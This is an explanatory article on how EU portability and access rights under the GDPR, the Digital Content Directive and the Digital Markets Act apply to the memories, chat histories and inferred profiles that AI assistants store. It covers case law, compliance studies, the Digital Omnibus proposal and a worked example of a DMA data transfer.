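# EU data portability rules and lock-in to AI assistants

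## Lock-in and the context an AI assistant stores

Data portability is the ability to obtain one's data from a service in a reusable form and move it to another. Several European Union (EU) laws give people and businesses some version of this ability, and some also require a company to let a rival's product work with its own. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, and their makers now store a growing amount of information about each user to tailor later answers. ChatGPT's memory feature dates from April 2024, according to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*. The EU had already adopted its four main portability laws by then, and regulators and courts have rarely applied them to an assistant's memory.

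### Switching costs, lock-in and multi-homing

A person who wants to change banks has to open a new account, close the old one, give the new number to an employer and a landlord, and set up every regular payment again. Economists call this a switching cost, meaning the money, effort or quality a user gives up by changing provider. The Oxford economist Paul Klemperer, who also uses the bank account as an example, traces such costs in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) to an investment that a customer has made in one seller and would have to repeat with any other. Lock-in occurs when switching costs are so high that users stay although they would prefer another service. The bank's customer can also keep the old account and open a second one. This is multi-homing, the use of two or more competing services at the same time. The customer doesn't have to leave the old bank, but still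 has to set up the second account.

The OECD's *Data portability, interoperability and digital platform competition* (2021), a background note for the organisation's competition committee, finds two main sources of lock-in to digital platforms. Users who switch leave behind the content they have given the platform, and they lose their connections to other people on it. The prospect of losing connections keeps people on a social network that their friends use, but it matters much less for an AI assistant, which works as well for someone whose friends all use a different one. Lock-in to an assistant therefore comes mainly from the material the user has built up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* describes a general shift of this kind, in which lasting advantage comes less from network size alone and more from a sustained understanding of individuals.

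An assistant without memory would cause little lock-in, because a user who switched to a competitor would lose only some habits. OpenAI illustrates what memory adds with a user who asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together, whereas with memory it draws on earlier chats about the user's camera, housing and flashes to recommend a specific trigger that fits them. OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature, but it also shows how memory can cause lock-in, since a rival assistant of equal quality would give the generic answer until the user had explained the equipment again.

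In *Protocols and Power* (2025), Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss of the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, compare a model without context to a borrowed phone, which is powerful but has none of the borrower's contacts, messages or log-ins. They argue that each conversation and uploaded file improves the results, better results attract more use, and more use produces more data, so the switching cost rises over time. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds a psychological cost for people who have confided in an assistant about their relationships or ways of coping. Both arguments are theoretical, and how many users actually stay because of their stored context is a separate, empirical question.

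There is also reason to expect stored context to cause weaker lock-in. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), whose partners include technology companies, develops tools for moving personal data between services. In 2024, DTI's *Digging in on personal AI portability* argued that differences in how models are trained and tuned for particular uses probably shape a user's experience far more than personal customisation does. If so, many people will choose an assistant for the quality of its model, whatever it has stored about them. Portability would also have a limited effect, because exporting personal data does not transfer one company's model to another.

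### The layers of stored context

Stored context is everything an AI assistant keeps about a user or customer and draws on in later sessions. Almost all of it is kept outside the model, which works from what it learned in training and from the text in its context window (the amount of text it can process at one time). DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) places the user's personal data in the software around the model, which engineers call a harness. The harness stores memories, files and permissions, and loads what seems relevant into the context window before the model runs. When the same company provides the assistant and the model, a user sees only one product, and separating the data from the rest can be technically awkward. Still, most kinds of stored context are ordinary text or files that another service could in principle read.

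The simplest layer is the chat history, a transcript of the user's prompts and the model's replies that the service saves. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes this search as separate from memory, with its own switch.

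A user can also ask an assistant to remember something, for instance by typing "remember that I'm travelling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company stores these saved memories separately from the chats, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came out of it. Anthropic keeps Claude's memories as a list of topics, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files that the user can open, correct or delete one at a time.

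Profiles that the system infers are harder to inspect. In a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", ChatGPT reviews many conversations and writes an up-to-date profile of the user without being asked to remember anything. It also revises earlier entries, so after the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went there. Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. The distinction between inferred profiles and saved memories is not always clear in practice. Claude adds topics to its memory during a chat whether or not the user asks, and ChatGPT can also save a detail without a request, so one list may contain both sentences that the user dictated and conclusions that the software drew.

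Custom instructions are simpler because the user writes them. They are a standing text, kept in the account's settings, about what the assistant should know and how it should answer. A project is a workspace that groups chats and uploaded files around one task. Anthropic gives each project its own memory and summary, separate from the user's other chats. ChatGPT can also draw on files in the user's Library. For someone who has used an assistant for work over many months, the way this material is organized may be nearly as useful as the files, most of which probably exist elsewhere too.

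Connections to other services differ from these because the data mostly stays where it was. A user gives the assistant access to an email account, a calendar or a photo collection, and the assistant's provider keeps the permission and any data the assistant has already fetched. In early 2026 Google described a feature for subscribers in the United States that lets Gemini use data from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and saved searches. Moure and colleagues distinguish permission to read, which gives an assistant information, from permission to write, which lets it send emails or change appointments. A permission normally covers one named application, so the user has to grant it again to a new assistant. OpenAI notes that after a user disconnects a service, app content already used in past conversations remains in them.

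Two further layers consist of numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An index of embeddings lets software find the chat about a "leaking tap" when the user asks about "that plumbing problem". The numbers are meaningful only relative to the model that computed them, and *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports that retrieval got worse when one index mixed the embeddings of two models. A new provider that receives the original text can compute a new index, so losing the old one mainly means extra computing time rather than lost information.

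Weights are the numbers inside a model, often many billions, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. Fine-tuning changes them through further training on a customer's examples, such as a company's past replies to complaints. This layer concerns businesses far more than private users. *MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for managing the memory of AI systems, describes knowledge in weights as expensive to update and difficult to interpret. This knowledge is also hard to separate from the provider's property, because a fine-tuned model either contains the provider's weights or is a small add-on that works only with them. The customer's training examples, by contrast, are ordinary files. OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to improve its general models, unless the user turns that setting off, but such training leaves no personal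 layer that the user could take away.

### Provided, observed and inferred data

Lawyers and economists classify personal data by origin, and much of the argument about portability depends on this classification. Provided data are what a user enters, such as "I am vegetarian" in a message to an assistant. Observed data are what a service records from the user's activity, such as the time spent on a page, the links clicked, or a request to an assistant for recipes every Sunday evening. Inferred data are what the service derives from provided or observed data, such as a note in an assistant's profile of the user that they cook for a family on a tight budget, if the user never mentioned it.

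A company puts work into deriving inferred data and may reveal something of its methods by handing them over. The OECD note gives this as grounds for leaving inferred data out of portability schemes. European data protection authorities took a similar position in the *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016, revised 2017), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines*, the authorities counted observed data, including activity logs and search histories, as data that the user had "provided", but excluded inferred data such as a credit score. The inclusion of observed data was controversial even then.

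Some of the data an assistant stores is hard to place in these categories. Prompts, custom instructions and uploaded files fit easily under provided data, but the model generates replies in response to the user's words and often revises them at the user's request. DTI argues that portability should include replies, because the user arguably helps to create them, and exclude data that a service derives for internal use and never shows to the user. A memory that the software writes and the user can see falls somewhere between the two. DTI also points out that a law covering only raw data would give providers an incentive to process incoming data by their own methods, keep the result and delete the original, leaving nothing to export.

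### Four things the law can require

The least demanding duty is to give users a copy of their data, which they request and download as an archive. According to DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), companies around the world now offer some version of this, largely because EU data protection law created the expectation. A copy is useful for safekeeping, but it helps with switching only if the new service can read it.

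In a direct transfer, the old provider sends the data to the new one at the user's request, so the user doesn't have to handle files. DTI reports that such transfers remain rare and doubts that technical difficulty is still a good excuse. Direct transfers also require someone to check that the recipient is who it claims to be and will keep the data safe.

Both of these normally happen once, and the transferred data start to go out of date immediately. Continuous access means that another company, with the user's permission, can keep fetching new data as the user generates them. It usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or functions from another. Continuous access may add little to a single transfer for someone who leaves an assistant for good, but it adds a lot for someone who multi-homes, because the second assistant needs regular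 updates to use what the user told the first one that morning.

Interoperability is the ability of two services to work together while both are in use. Continuous access already requires some interoperability, as the OECD note points out, but interoperability can also cover functions. An assistant needs access to data to read the calendar on a phone, and access to functions to set the alarm, answer to a spoken wake word or send a message through another app. Some interoperability exists without any legal duty to provide it. For example, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Moure and colleagues favour the protocol but concede that it reaches only what each service chooses to open. They see a possible need for regulation where large platforms restrict access.

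### The EU laws concerned

Four EU laws each impose at least one of these duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the Digital Content Directive covers consumer contracts for digital products. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for gatekeepers, the large companies that the European Commission has designated for services such as search engines and operating systems. The Data Act covers connected products and cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet.

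| Law | Who must comply | Who benefits | In application since |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, including foreign ones that offer services to people in the EU | Individuals | May 2018 |
| Digital Content Directive | Businesses that supply digital content or services to consumers | Consumers | January 2022, through national laws |
| DMA | Gatekeepers, for the services named in their designation | Users, companies that users authorise, business customers and rival providers | May 2023; the first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024 |
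| Data Act | Cloud and online software providers; makers of connected products and others that hold the products' data | Customers of those services; users of those products | September 2025 |

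## The portability rights every user has: data protection and consumer law

The GDPR and the Digital Content Directive give users the same rights whatever the size of the online service. Article 20 of the GDPR gives users a right to data portability. Article 15 gives them a right of access, which covers more data but sets weaker requirements for the format. Article 16(4) of the directive lets consumers recover some content that isn't personal data.

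### When Article 20 applies

Article 20 lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and pass them on to another controller. The data must concern the person who asks. This includes data stored under a code number instead of a name, if the company can clearly link the code to the person, but not anonymous data. Many records concern several people. A phone company's call history, for example, lists everyone the subscriber has spoken to, but the Article 29 Working Party advised companies to hand over such records because they also concern the subscriber.

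The right covers only data the company still holds. A music service that keeps no record of the songs played has no listening history to export, and Article 20 doesn't require it to start keeping one. The processing must also be automated, which excludes most paper files and makes little difference online.

Portability also depends on the company's legal basis for using the data. Of the six bases the GDPR recognises, only consent and a contract with the person trigger portability, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to data portability (Article 20 of the GDPR)*. A streaming service generally needs to process data about the songs a subscriber plays to perform the contract, so those data are portable. A bank screens a customer's payments for money laundering under a legal obligation, so the customer can't demand the results under Article 20.

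For online services, the most important exclusion is "legitimate interests", a legal basis that allows a company to use data for its own purposes unless the user's interests outweigh them. A music service might rely on it to detect fraud or study its audience. Companies can therefore narrow the right to portability through the legal basis they choose, although the basis must fit the processing and a regulator or court can reject it. A listening history that the service needs for its contract with the user should stay portable even if the marketing department also uses it on another basis.

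### What counts as "provided"

Article 20 of the GDPR covers only data that the person has "provided", a word the regulation doesn't define. The regulators' 2017 guidelines count a music service subscriber's playlists and recorded listening history as provided, but not a taste profile that the service infers from them.

The Article 29 Working Party defended the inclusion of observed data mainly by appealing to the purpose of the right, which would otherwise lack "its full value". This is a good argument. If "provided" meant only what a user types into a form, the right would mostly yield a name, an address and an age, which the user could retype at the new service in a minute. It would leave out records the user can't retype, such as years of listening history. The guidelines also point out that people who receive observed data learn what a company records about them, and can then decide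 how much to reveal.

The wording is less favourable to the regulators, since few people would say they "provide" their location to an app by walking around with a phone. The European Commission, which had drafted the GDPR, wrote to the regulators to express concern that their reading was too broad, according to 7wData's *European Commission, experts uneasy over WP29 data portability interpretation*. The regulators kept their interpretation, and the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, endorsed the guidelines at its first meeting, as the Board's *Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679, WP242 rev.01* records. Such guidelines influence national authorities but do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle what "provided" means.

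The exclusion of inferred data is harder to justify by the aim of preventing lock-in. A taste profile may be what makes a subscriber reluctant to leave, so a reading based on that aim would include it. The regulators instead excluded it because the service creates the profile by analysing what the subscriber did. This reasoning fits the word "provided" well. It also protects the company's investment, although recording behaviour costs money too, and the guidelines do not exempt observed data for that reason.

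Secrecy is a weaker reason for excluding inferred data. Article 20(4) already protects the rights of others, which can include trade secrets, and the guidelines allow a company to deliver data in a form that doesn't reveal those secrets. People can also see inferred data about themselves through the right of access, so the exclusion mainly denies them a reusable format rather than the information. The exclusion can also be partly avoided, because under the guidelines, data that a new service receives through a transfer can count as "provided" to that service and so become portable again. By the same logic, a subscriber who obtains a profile through an access request and uploads it to another company's service has provided it to that company.

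### What the company must deliver

Users must receive their data "in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 20 GDPR Right to data portability*). The law doesn't specify a format because it applies to everything from bank statements to heart-rate readings. Where an industry has no usual format, the Article 29 Working Party recommended open ones such as JSON and CSV, which store data in labelled fields or in rows and columns. A format that requires an expensive licence is inadequate. The export should also include enough metadata, or information describing the data, for another program to interpret it. The Working Party's guidelines give the example of an email inbox exported as PDF files, which would probably fall short because a new email program couldn't easily sort the messages by sender or rebuild the conversations.

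The company has one month to respond and can extend this to three months in total for a complex request if it explains the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must still reply and tell the person how to complain. The export is free unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because the person keeps repeating it. A company can't charge or refuse because of the cost of building an export system. It must check that the request comes from the account holder, and an ordinary login is often enough.

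Exporting data has no effect on the account. The subscriber can go on using the old service, which keeps its copy until the normal retention period ends or the subscriber asks for deletion. Article 20 therefore supports using several services at once (multi-homing) as well as switching, but it doesn't oblige a company to keep the second service up to date. The guidelines suggest an API through which users could fetch only what has changed since their last download, as a practical way to answer requests, but the GDPR doesn't require one.

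### Direct transfer and the receiving service

A user can also ask the old service to send the data directly to the new one, but only "where technically feasible". Recital 68, a paragraph of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, encourages companies to develop interoperable formats but does not oblige them to adopt or maintain technically compatible systems. Two music services could therefore both comply with the law and have no way to transfer a playlist between them.

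Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a direct transfer is feasible when the two systems can communicate securely and the receiving system is technically able to take the data. A company that declines must explain the obstacle to the user. The GDPR also forbids companies to hinder a transfer, and the guidelines list fees, excessive delay and deliberately garbled data as examples of hindrance. Still, a company that never builds a connection can truthfully report that none exists. Critics cited in a 2024 article, *What if you move on from your AI companion*, argue that the feasibility condition may discourage companies from setting standards, since a standard would make transfers feasible and so oblige companies to make them.

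The new service has no duty to import the data, and it may accept only some of it. If it accepts any, it becomes responsible for that data under the GDPR and may keep only what it needs for its own service. For example, a budgeting app that receives a year of bank transactions need not keep every detail once it has sorted the payments into categories. Because the law does not require imports, users have to rely on competition, which gives new services a reason to accept imports as a way to win customers.

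### Other people's data

An export often includes information about people who never asked for a transfer. Article 20(4) provides that portability must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. A strict reading would empty many exports, since an address book consists of other people's details. The Article 29 Working Party placed most of the restriction on the recipient. For example, the old email provider should hand over the whole contact directory, but the new one may use it only to let the user look up and write to those contacts, not to send them advertising or build profiles of them.

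Shared playlists raise the same problem on a small scale, because a friend's name and choices appear beside the subscriber's own. The guidelines recommend tools that let users leave other people's data out of an export, and ways for those people to consent to a transfer. Both are good practice but not legally required. A company can't refuse an entire export just because it contains trade secrets or another person's name.

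### The right of access and the meaning of a "copy"

Article 15 entitles people to find out whether a company processes data about them, to learn what it uses the data for, and to receive a copy. The right doesn't depend on consent or a contract. It also isn't limited to data the person "provided", so it covers inferred data, as the guidelines on portability confirm. The Court of Justice has long read "personal data" broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a candidate's written answers in an accountancy exam and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. An assessment of someone can therefore be their personal data even if another person wrote it.

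The Court explained what a copy is in *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023). An Austrian man had asked CRIF, an agency that assesses creditworthiness, for emails and database extracts containing his data, and the agency sent him a summary. The Court held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, so a general description isn't enough. The person has a right to extracts from documents, or to whole documents, only where these are essential for understanding the data and exercising GDPR rights. On this basis, a music subscriber could demand the actual entries of a taste profile, but wouldn't automatically receive the internal report that contains them.

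In *FT v DW*, a second judgment from the same year, a dentist asked a patient to pay for a copy of his records. The Court ruled that the first copy is free and that the patient didn't have to give a reason, even though he wanted the records for a possible malpractice claim. By this reasoning, a person who requests a copy of their data to try a competing service doesn't have to give a reason either.

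Companies often object that disclosing inferred data would reveal how their systems work. The Court dealt with a related objection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles behind the score. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right of access and decides what she can see.

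In practice, though, the right of access is a poor substitute for portability. Article 15 requires companies to answer electronic requests in a "commonly used electronic form", which can be a PDF. It doesn't require them to structure the data for software or send them to a competitor. A subscriber who wants to move a taste profile may therefore end up with a readable document that the next service can't process automatically. This is less of an obstacle if the next service can interpret ordinary text, as AI assistants can.

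### Content that is not personal data

The EU adopted the Digital Content Directive in 2019 to give consumers remedies when a digital product is defective. It covers contracts in which the consumer pays a price, and most contracts in which the consumer supplies personal data instead. When such a contract ends, Article 16(4) requires the trader, on request, to make available any content, other than personal data, that the consumer provided or created while using the service. The consumer can retrieve it free of charge, within a reasonable time and in a commonly used, machine-readable format.

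The directive's preamble mentions images, video and audio files. For example, an instrumental track composed in an online music studio may contain no information about its composer, and so not be personal data. But it is not always clear whether a work is personal data. Under *Nowak*, a text that reflects its writer's thinking can be, and a company might store a track with the composer's name attached. Where the GDPR applies, it takes precedence, and the composer would use Article 20 instead. Together the two laws should leave few gaps for creative work, but a consumer may not know which one to cite.

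The larger restriction is that Article 16 applies only when the consumer terminates the contract under the directive, which requires a specific ground. The consumer can terminate if the trader fails to supply the service, supplies one that doesn't conform to the contract and doesn't fix it, or changes the service in a way that harms the consumer's use of it more than slightly. In the last case, the consumer normally has 30 days to terminate. Someone who cancels simply because a rival has become better has no claim under Article 16(4), so the provision does little for competition between services that work. Member states remain free to extend the rule to ordinary cancellations.

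The directive also contains three exceptions. The trader need not return content that is of no use outside its own service, such as a costume for a character in an online game. Nor must it return content that relates only to the consumer's activity on the service, such as the kind of usage record that the GDPR guidelines treat as portable. Finally, it need not return content that it has combined with other data and can't separate, or can separate only with disproportionate effort. A consumer who leaves can still claim a copy of content made jointly with other consumers, such as a co-written track, though the directive allows the trader to keep using the track if the other composers still use it.

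### Compliance and enforcement

To test the GDPR's right to data portability, Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson sent 230 requests to a wide range of companies for *The right to data portability in practice* (2019). The file formats they received varied greatly, and some didn't meet the GDPR's requirements. Several companies also confused portability with other rights, such as the right of access. They sent the requests in the GDPR's first year, when many companies were still setting up their procedures.

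Users who export their data may still find no other service that can import it. Emmanuel Syrmoudis, Stefan Mager and colleagues examined exports and imports at 182 online services, including the 100 most visited websites in Germany, for *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021). The most popular services exported significantly more data than their smaller competitors and offered more ways to import data. This was a surprise, because under economic theory large companies should release as little data as they can. The researchers attributed the result to the lack of infrastructure for direct transfers between services. A market leader that lets customers export more data will lose few of them if they have no convenient way to move it to another service.

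Compliance with access requests has been uneven too. *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), by Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann, reports on requests sent to the vendors of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and 19% to 26% of vendors could not be reached or never replied. The success rate fell between the GDPR's start in 2018 and the last round. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann blamed vendors' handling of requests by hand and by email. Large services with a download button in the account settings probably do better, and none of these studies shows how AI companies respond today.

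Few people seem to use the right to portability. In its first review of the GDPR, in June 2020, the Commission found that effective use was limited to a few sectors, such as banking and telecommunications, and called for standard formats and interfaces. *What if you move on from your AI companion* cites a 2022 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals which suggests that people seldom exercise the right and that disputes about it rarely reach court. People might not want to move their data, might not know of the right, or might have found that they can do little with an export, and a count of requests can't show which.

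A person whose request fails can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The best-known fine in the music business concerns access. In January 2019 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained about Spotify and several other streaming services, and in June 2023 the Swedish authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor (about €5 million) because it had given people their data without explaining clearly enough how it used that data. Spotify said it would appeal. The fine came more than four years after the complaint, far longer than most people would wait before choosing another music service.

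Courts have sometimes helped individuals more directly. Six Uber drivers used the right of access to request data on how the company's software assigned trips, set prices and used ratings, and drivers for the ride company Ola brought a similar case under the same right. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

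Italy's competition authority opened a case on data portability in 2022 after Hoda, which runs an app for people who want to gather and profit from their own data, complained that Google was obstructing transfers. The authority closed the case in 2023 when Google promised to make exports easier and to let other companies test a direct transfer tool early. Competition law allowed the authority to obtain measures that Article 20 leaves optional, but only because Google had market power.

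### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify several digital laws. The Commission estimates it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 100 civil society organisations oppose it as an attack on digital protections. The package would not change the wording of Article 20, and MediaLaws' *digital omnibus legislative tracker* doesn't list the Digital Content Directive among the laws to be amended. The proposal would affect the right of access more directly.

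Under the Commission's draft, a company could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive. The dental patient in *FT v DW* wanted evidence for a claim, a purpose that companies could challenge under the new rule. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past disputes over workers' data, including the Uber and Ola cases. Turki reports their conclusion that workers would find it harder to obtain the same results. The exercise is hypothetical and the institute has a side in the debate, so it can't predict how courts would decide, but employers would have good reason to try the argument it identifies.

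Companies could try a similar argument against people who want to switch. A music service might refuse to supply a subscriber's taste profile by arguing that the subscriber wants it for a competitor, a purpose unrelated to data protection. The subscriber could answer that control over one's data is a central aim of the GDPR and that the law encourages transfers. Companies could not raise this objection to Article 20 requests, because the Commission's new ground for refusal applies only to access requests. Inferred data would be the most exposed, since people can obtain them only through access requests.

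The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, on which both rights depend. Information about a person would not necessarily count as personal data for a company that couldn't identify them, even if someone else could. The change would probably have mattered little for a service whose users log in to an account, because the provider knows whose data it holds. The national governments rejected the new definition. A first draft in the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026). The Council's final position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymised data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

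The Council agreed on that position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position. A joint draft report by two of its committees, published in June, largely preserves safeguards for people's data rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The committees plan to vote in February 2027, and Parliament can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission only after it has settled its position. As of December 2026, the GDPR's rights of access and portability therefore apply unchanged, and a company can't yet refuse a request on the grounds that the Commission has proposed.

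## The continuous portability duty in the Digital Markets Act

Article 6(9) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to keep a second service up to date and to build a connection for direct transfers, neither of which the GDPR requires. The duty applies only to gatekeepers, and only for the core platform services that the Commission names when it designates them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the first review of the law, counted seven gatekeepers with 23 such services in April 2026, including Google Search, Instagram, TikTok and Apple's iOS. An AI assistant that is part of a designated service may have to release its users' data, and any assistant can receive data from such a service with the user's permission.

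### The wording of Article 6(9)

The most detailed interpretation of Article 6(9) is still a draft. In October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published joint guidelines for consultation on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. More than 100 organisations and individuals responded, and the Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the final text. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that timing in May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). The final text doesn't seem to have appeared yet, as the download page for the EDPB's *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements* (2026), dated 2 December, still lists only the October 2025 version. Even final guidelines would not bind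 the courts, but the Commission alone supervises compliance with the DMA, so gatekeepers have good reason to treat the draft as an indication of what the Commission will require.

Gatekeepers must provide portability to "end users and third parties authorised by an end user". An end user is any person or organisation that uses the service other than to offer goods or services to others. The authorised third party can make the request itself. Unlike the GDPR, the DMA doesn't make direct transfers depend on technical feasibility.

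The data must be "provided by the end user or generated through the activity of the end user". For gatekeepers, the second half of this phrase largely settles the dispute over whether observed data count as "provided" under the GDPR. The Commission and the EDPB include sign-up details and saved playlists, but also records of how someone used the service, IP addresses, locations and device settings. They also include data that never leave the user's phone, even if the gatekeeper doesn't use them, but exclude data that the gatekeeper derives or infers. The DMA itself doesn't mention inferred data, so a user could argue that an advertising profile is also "generated through" their activity. It is more natural to read the profile as generated by the gatekeeper's analysis, but no court has decided the point.

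The duty also covers only data from the use of "the relevant core platform service". A person can demand their Google Search history but not their Gmail messages, because the Commission decided in 2023 not to designate Gmail. They have to rely on the GDPR for those messages.

Access must be "free of charge" for both the user and the company that receives the data, and the gatekeeper must also supply the tools. Access must also be "effective", which in the draft means that users can select particular kinds of data and a time period, and that the recipient gets the data in a format it can use immediately. The gatekeeper's screens should be easy to find and neutrally worded.

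The requirement of "continuous and real-time access" is the clearest difference between this duty and the GDPR. The Commission and the Board interpret it as an uninterrupted flow of data, updated as soon as possible after the user enters or generates something new. One request should be able to cover both existing and future data, and the user should be able to keep the flow running for as long as they have an account.

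### Differences from the GDPR

| | GDPR, Article 20 | DMA, Article 6(9) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any organisation that decides why and how to process the data | Gatekeepers, for their designated services |
| Who can make a request | The person the data concern | End users and the companies they authorise |
| Data | Personal data the person provided, if the company relies on consent or a contract | Data the user provided or generated through activity, whatever the legal basis |
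| Timing | One copy, normally within a month | Continuous and real-time access |
| Direct transfer | Where technically feasible | Required, with free tools |
| Enforcement | National data protection authorities and courts | The Commission; national courts can also hear private claims |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeated infringement |

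The DMA's portability duty applies whatever the legal basis for processing the data, so a gatekeeper can't narrow the right by relying on its legitimate interests. The gatekeeper also doesn't need separate consent to release the data, because a legal obligation is a valid basis for processing under the GDPR.

The DMA also covers more information about other people, because a gatekeeper must hand over everything the user provided or generated, including a friend's messages in a shared conversation. To limit the harm, the EDPB and the Commission want gatekeepers to let users exclude such data and to warn them that they are responsible for what they request. If the gatekeeper has already identified the other people, they should be able to see on a dashboard who received their data. They would learn of the transfer only afterwards, and neither law lets them veto it.

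The European Commission enforces the duty, so one authority can deal continuously with seven companies. The Commission reports that gatekeepers have improved their tools after discussions with it. But it acts on the market as a whole and can decline to pursue an individual complaint, so someone whose transfer fails may do better with a data protection authority or a court.

### The parallel right of business users

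Article 6(10) gives companies that sell or advertise through a gatekeeper a similar right to the data that they and their customers generate there. Access must again be continuous, in real time and free, and it covers both individual records and totals. A merchant on Amazon can fetch its sales records automatically, for instance to show them to a lender, using a tool that Amazon charges for outside the EU. An app developer can see how often its app crashes, and the European Commission says Apple has created over 50 new reports for developers.

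Under Article 6(10), a business can obtain its customers' personal data only if they consent and the data relate directly to their use of its product. The gatekeeper will usually run the consent screen. In *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Bologa (2026) warns that the right means little to a merchant if obtaining valid consent becomes "an obstacle course". The business can also authorise another company to collect the data, but that company may process them only on the business's behalf. The developer of an AI assistant sold through an app store can therefore use Article 6(10) to get information about the app's own users and performance. To learn what those users do elsewhere on a gatekeeper's platform, the developer needs their authorisation under Article 6(9).

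### A transfer from start to finish

A user of a small company's AI assistant for planning holidays might want it to know which places they have looked up on Google. On a page for developers, the European Commission uses Search history to illustrate Article 6(9).

The company first has to obtain access to the gatekeeper's programming interface, through a procedure that differs between gatekeepers. Apple's *Requesting portability of data for users in the European Union* describes a request form, open to members of its developer programme, with questions about the company's business and its intended use of the data. Depending on the gatekeeper, this check can come before or after a user gives permission.

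The assistant then sends the user to Google to authorise the transfer. Under the draft guidelines, being signed in to the account is normally enough to prove the user's identity, and the gatekeeper should ask for more proof only if it has reasonable doubts. The user sees which data the assistant requests and decides how long it may access them. Google allows up to 180 days per authorisation. If the recipient is in a country whose data protection the EU hasn't recognised as adequate, such as China, the EDPB and the Commission also want the gatekeeper to explain the risks and obtain explicit consent. Transfers to a US company don't need this consent if the company participates in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, whose members commit to certain privacy rules.

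Google's Data Portability API now gives the assistant the search history. The gatekeeper must encrypt the transmission and keep proof of the authorisation, but it isn't responsible for what happens to the data after the transfer. The assistant's provider becomes responsible under the GDPR for its copy.

An assistant can make a single request to receive new data from Alphabet, Google's parent company, every day, week or month. That is probably enough for holiday planning, but an assistant that helps someone through the working day would need more frequent updates. Under the draft guidelines, daily updates may not count as "real-time", and a 180-day limit is hard to reconcile with a user's freedom to continue the transfers indefinitely. The Commission mentions the limit on its developer page without criticising it, so the final guidelines may have to resolve the discrepancy.

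The user can withdraw the permission or let it expire. Either ends the supply of new data, but the assistant still has the data it already received, and the user has to ask its provider separately to delete it. People can easily forget such a permission, so the draft allows gatekeepers to send reminders about long-running transfers at most once every three months, and users could turn these off.

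### The tools and their uptake

Gatekeepers built many of their interfaces to comply with the GDPR and later extended them for the DMA. Alphabet added recurring access and let recipients choose the period that a request for past data covers. Meta merged two older tools for downloading and transferring data into a single tool, Export Your Information. Its users can now choose a destination and have their data sent there daily, monthly or yearly, for between one and three years. Daily transfers could keep a second service reasonably current, while yearly ones are more useful as backups.

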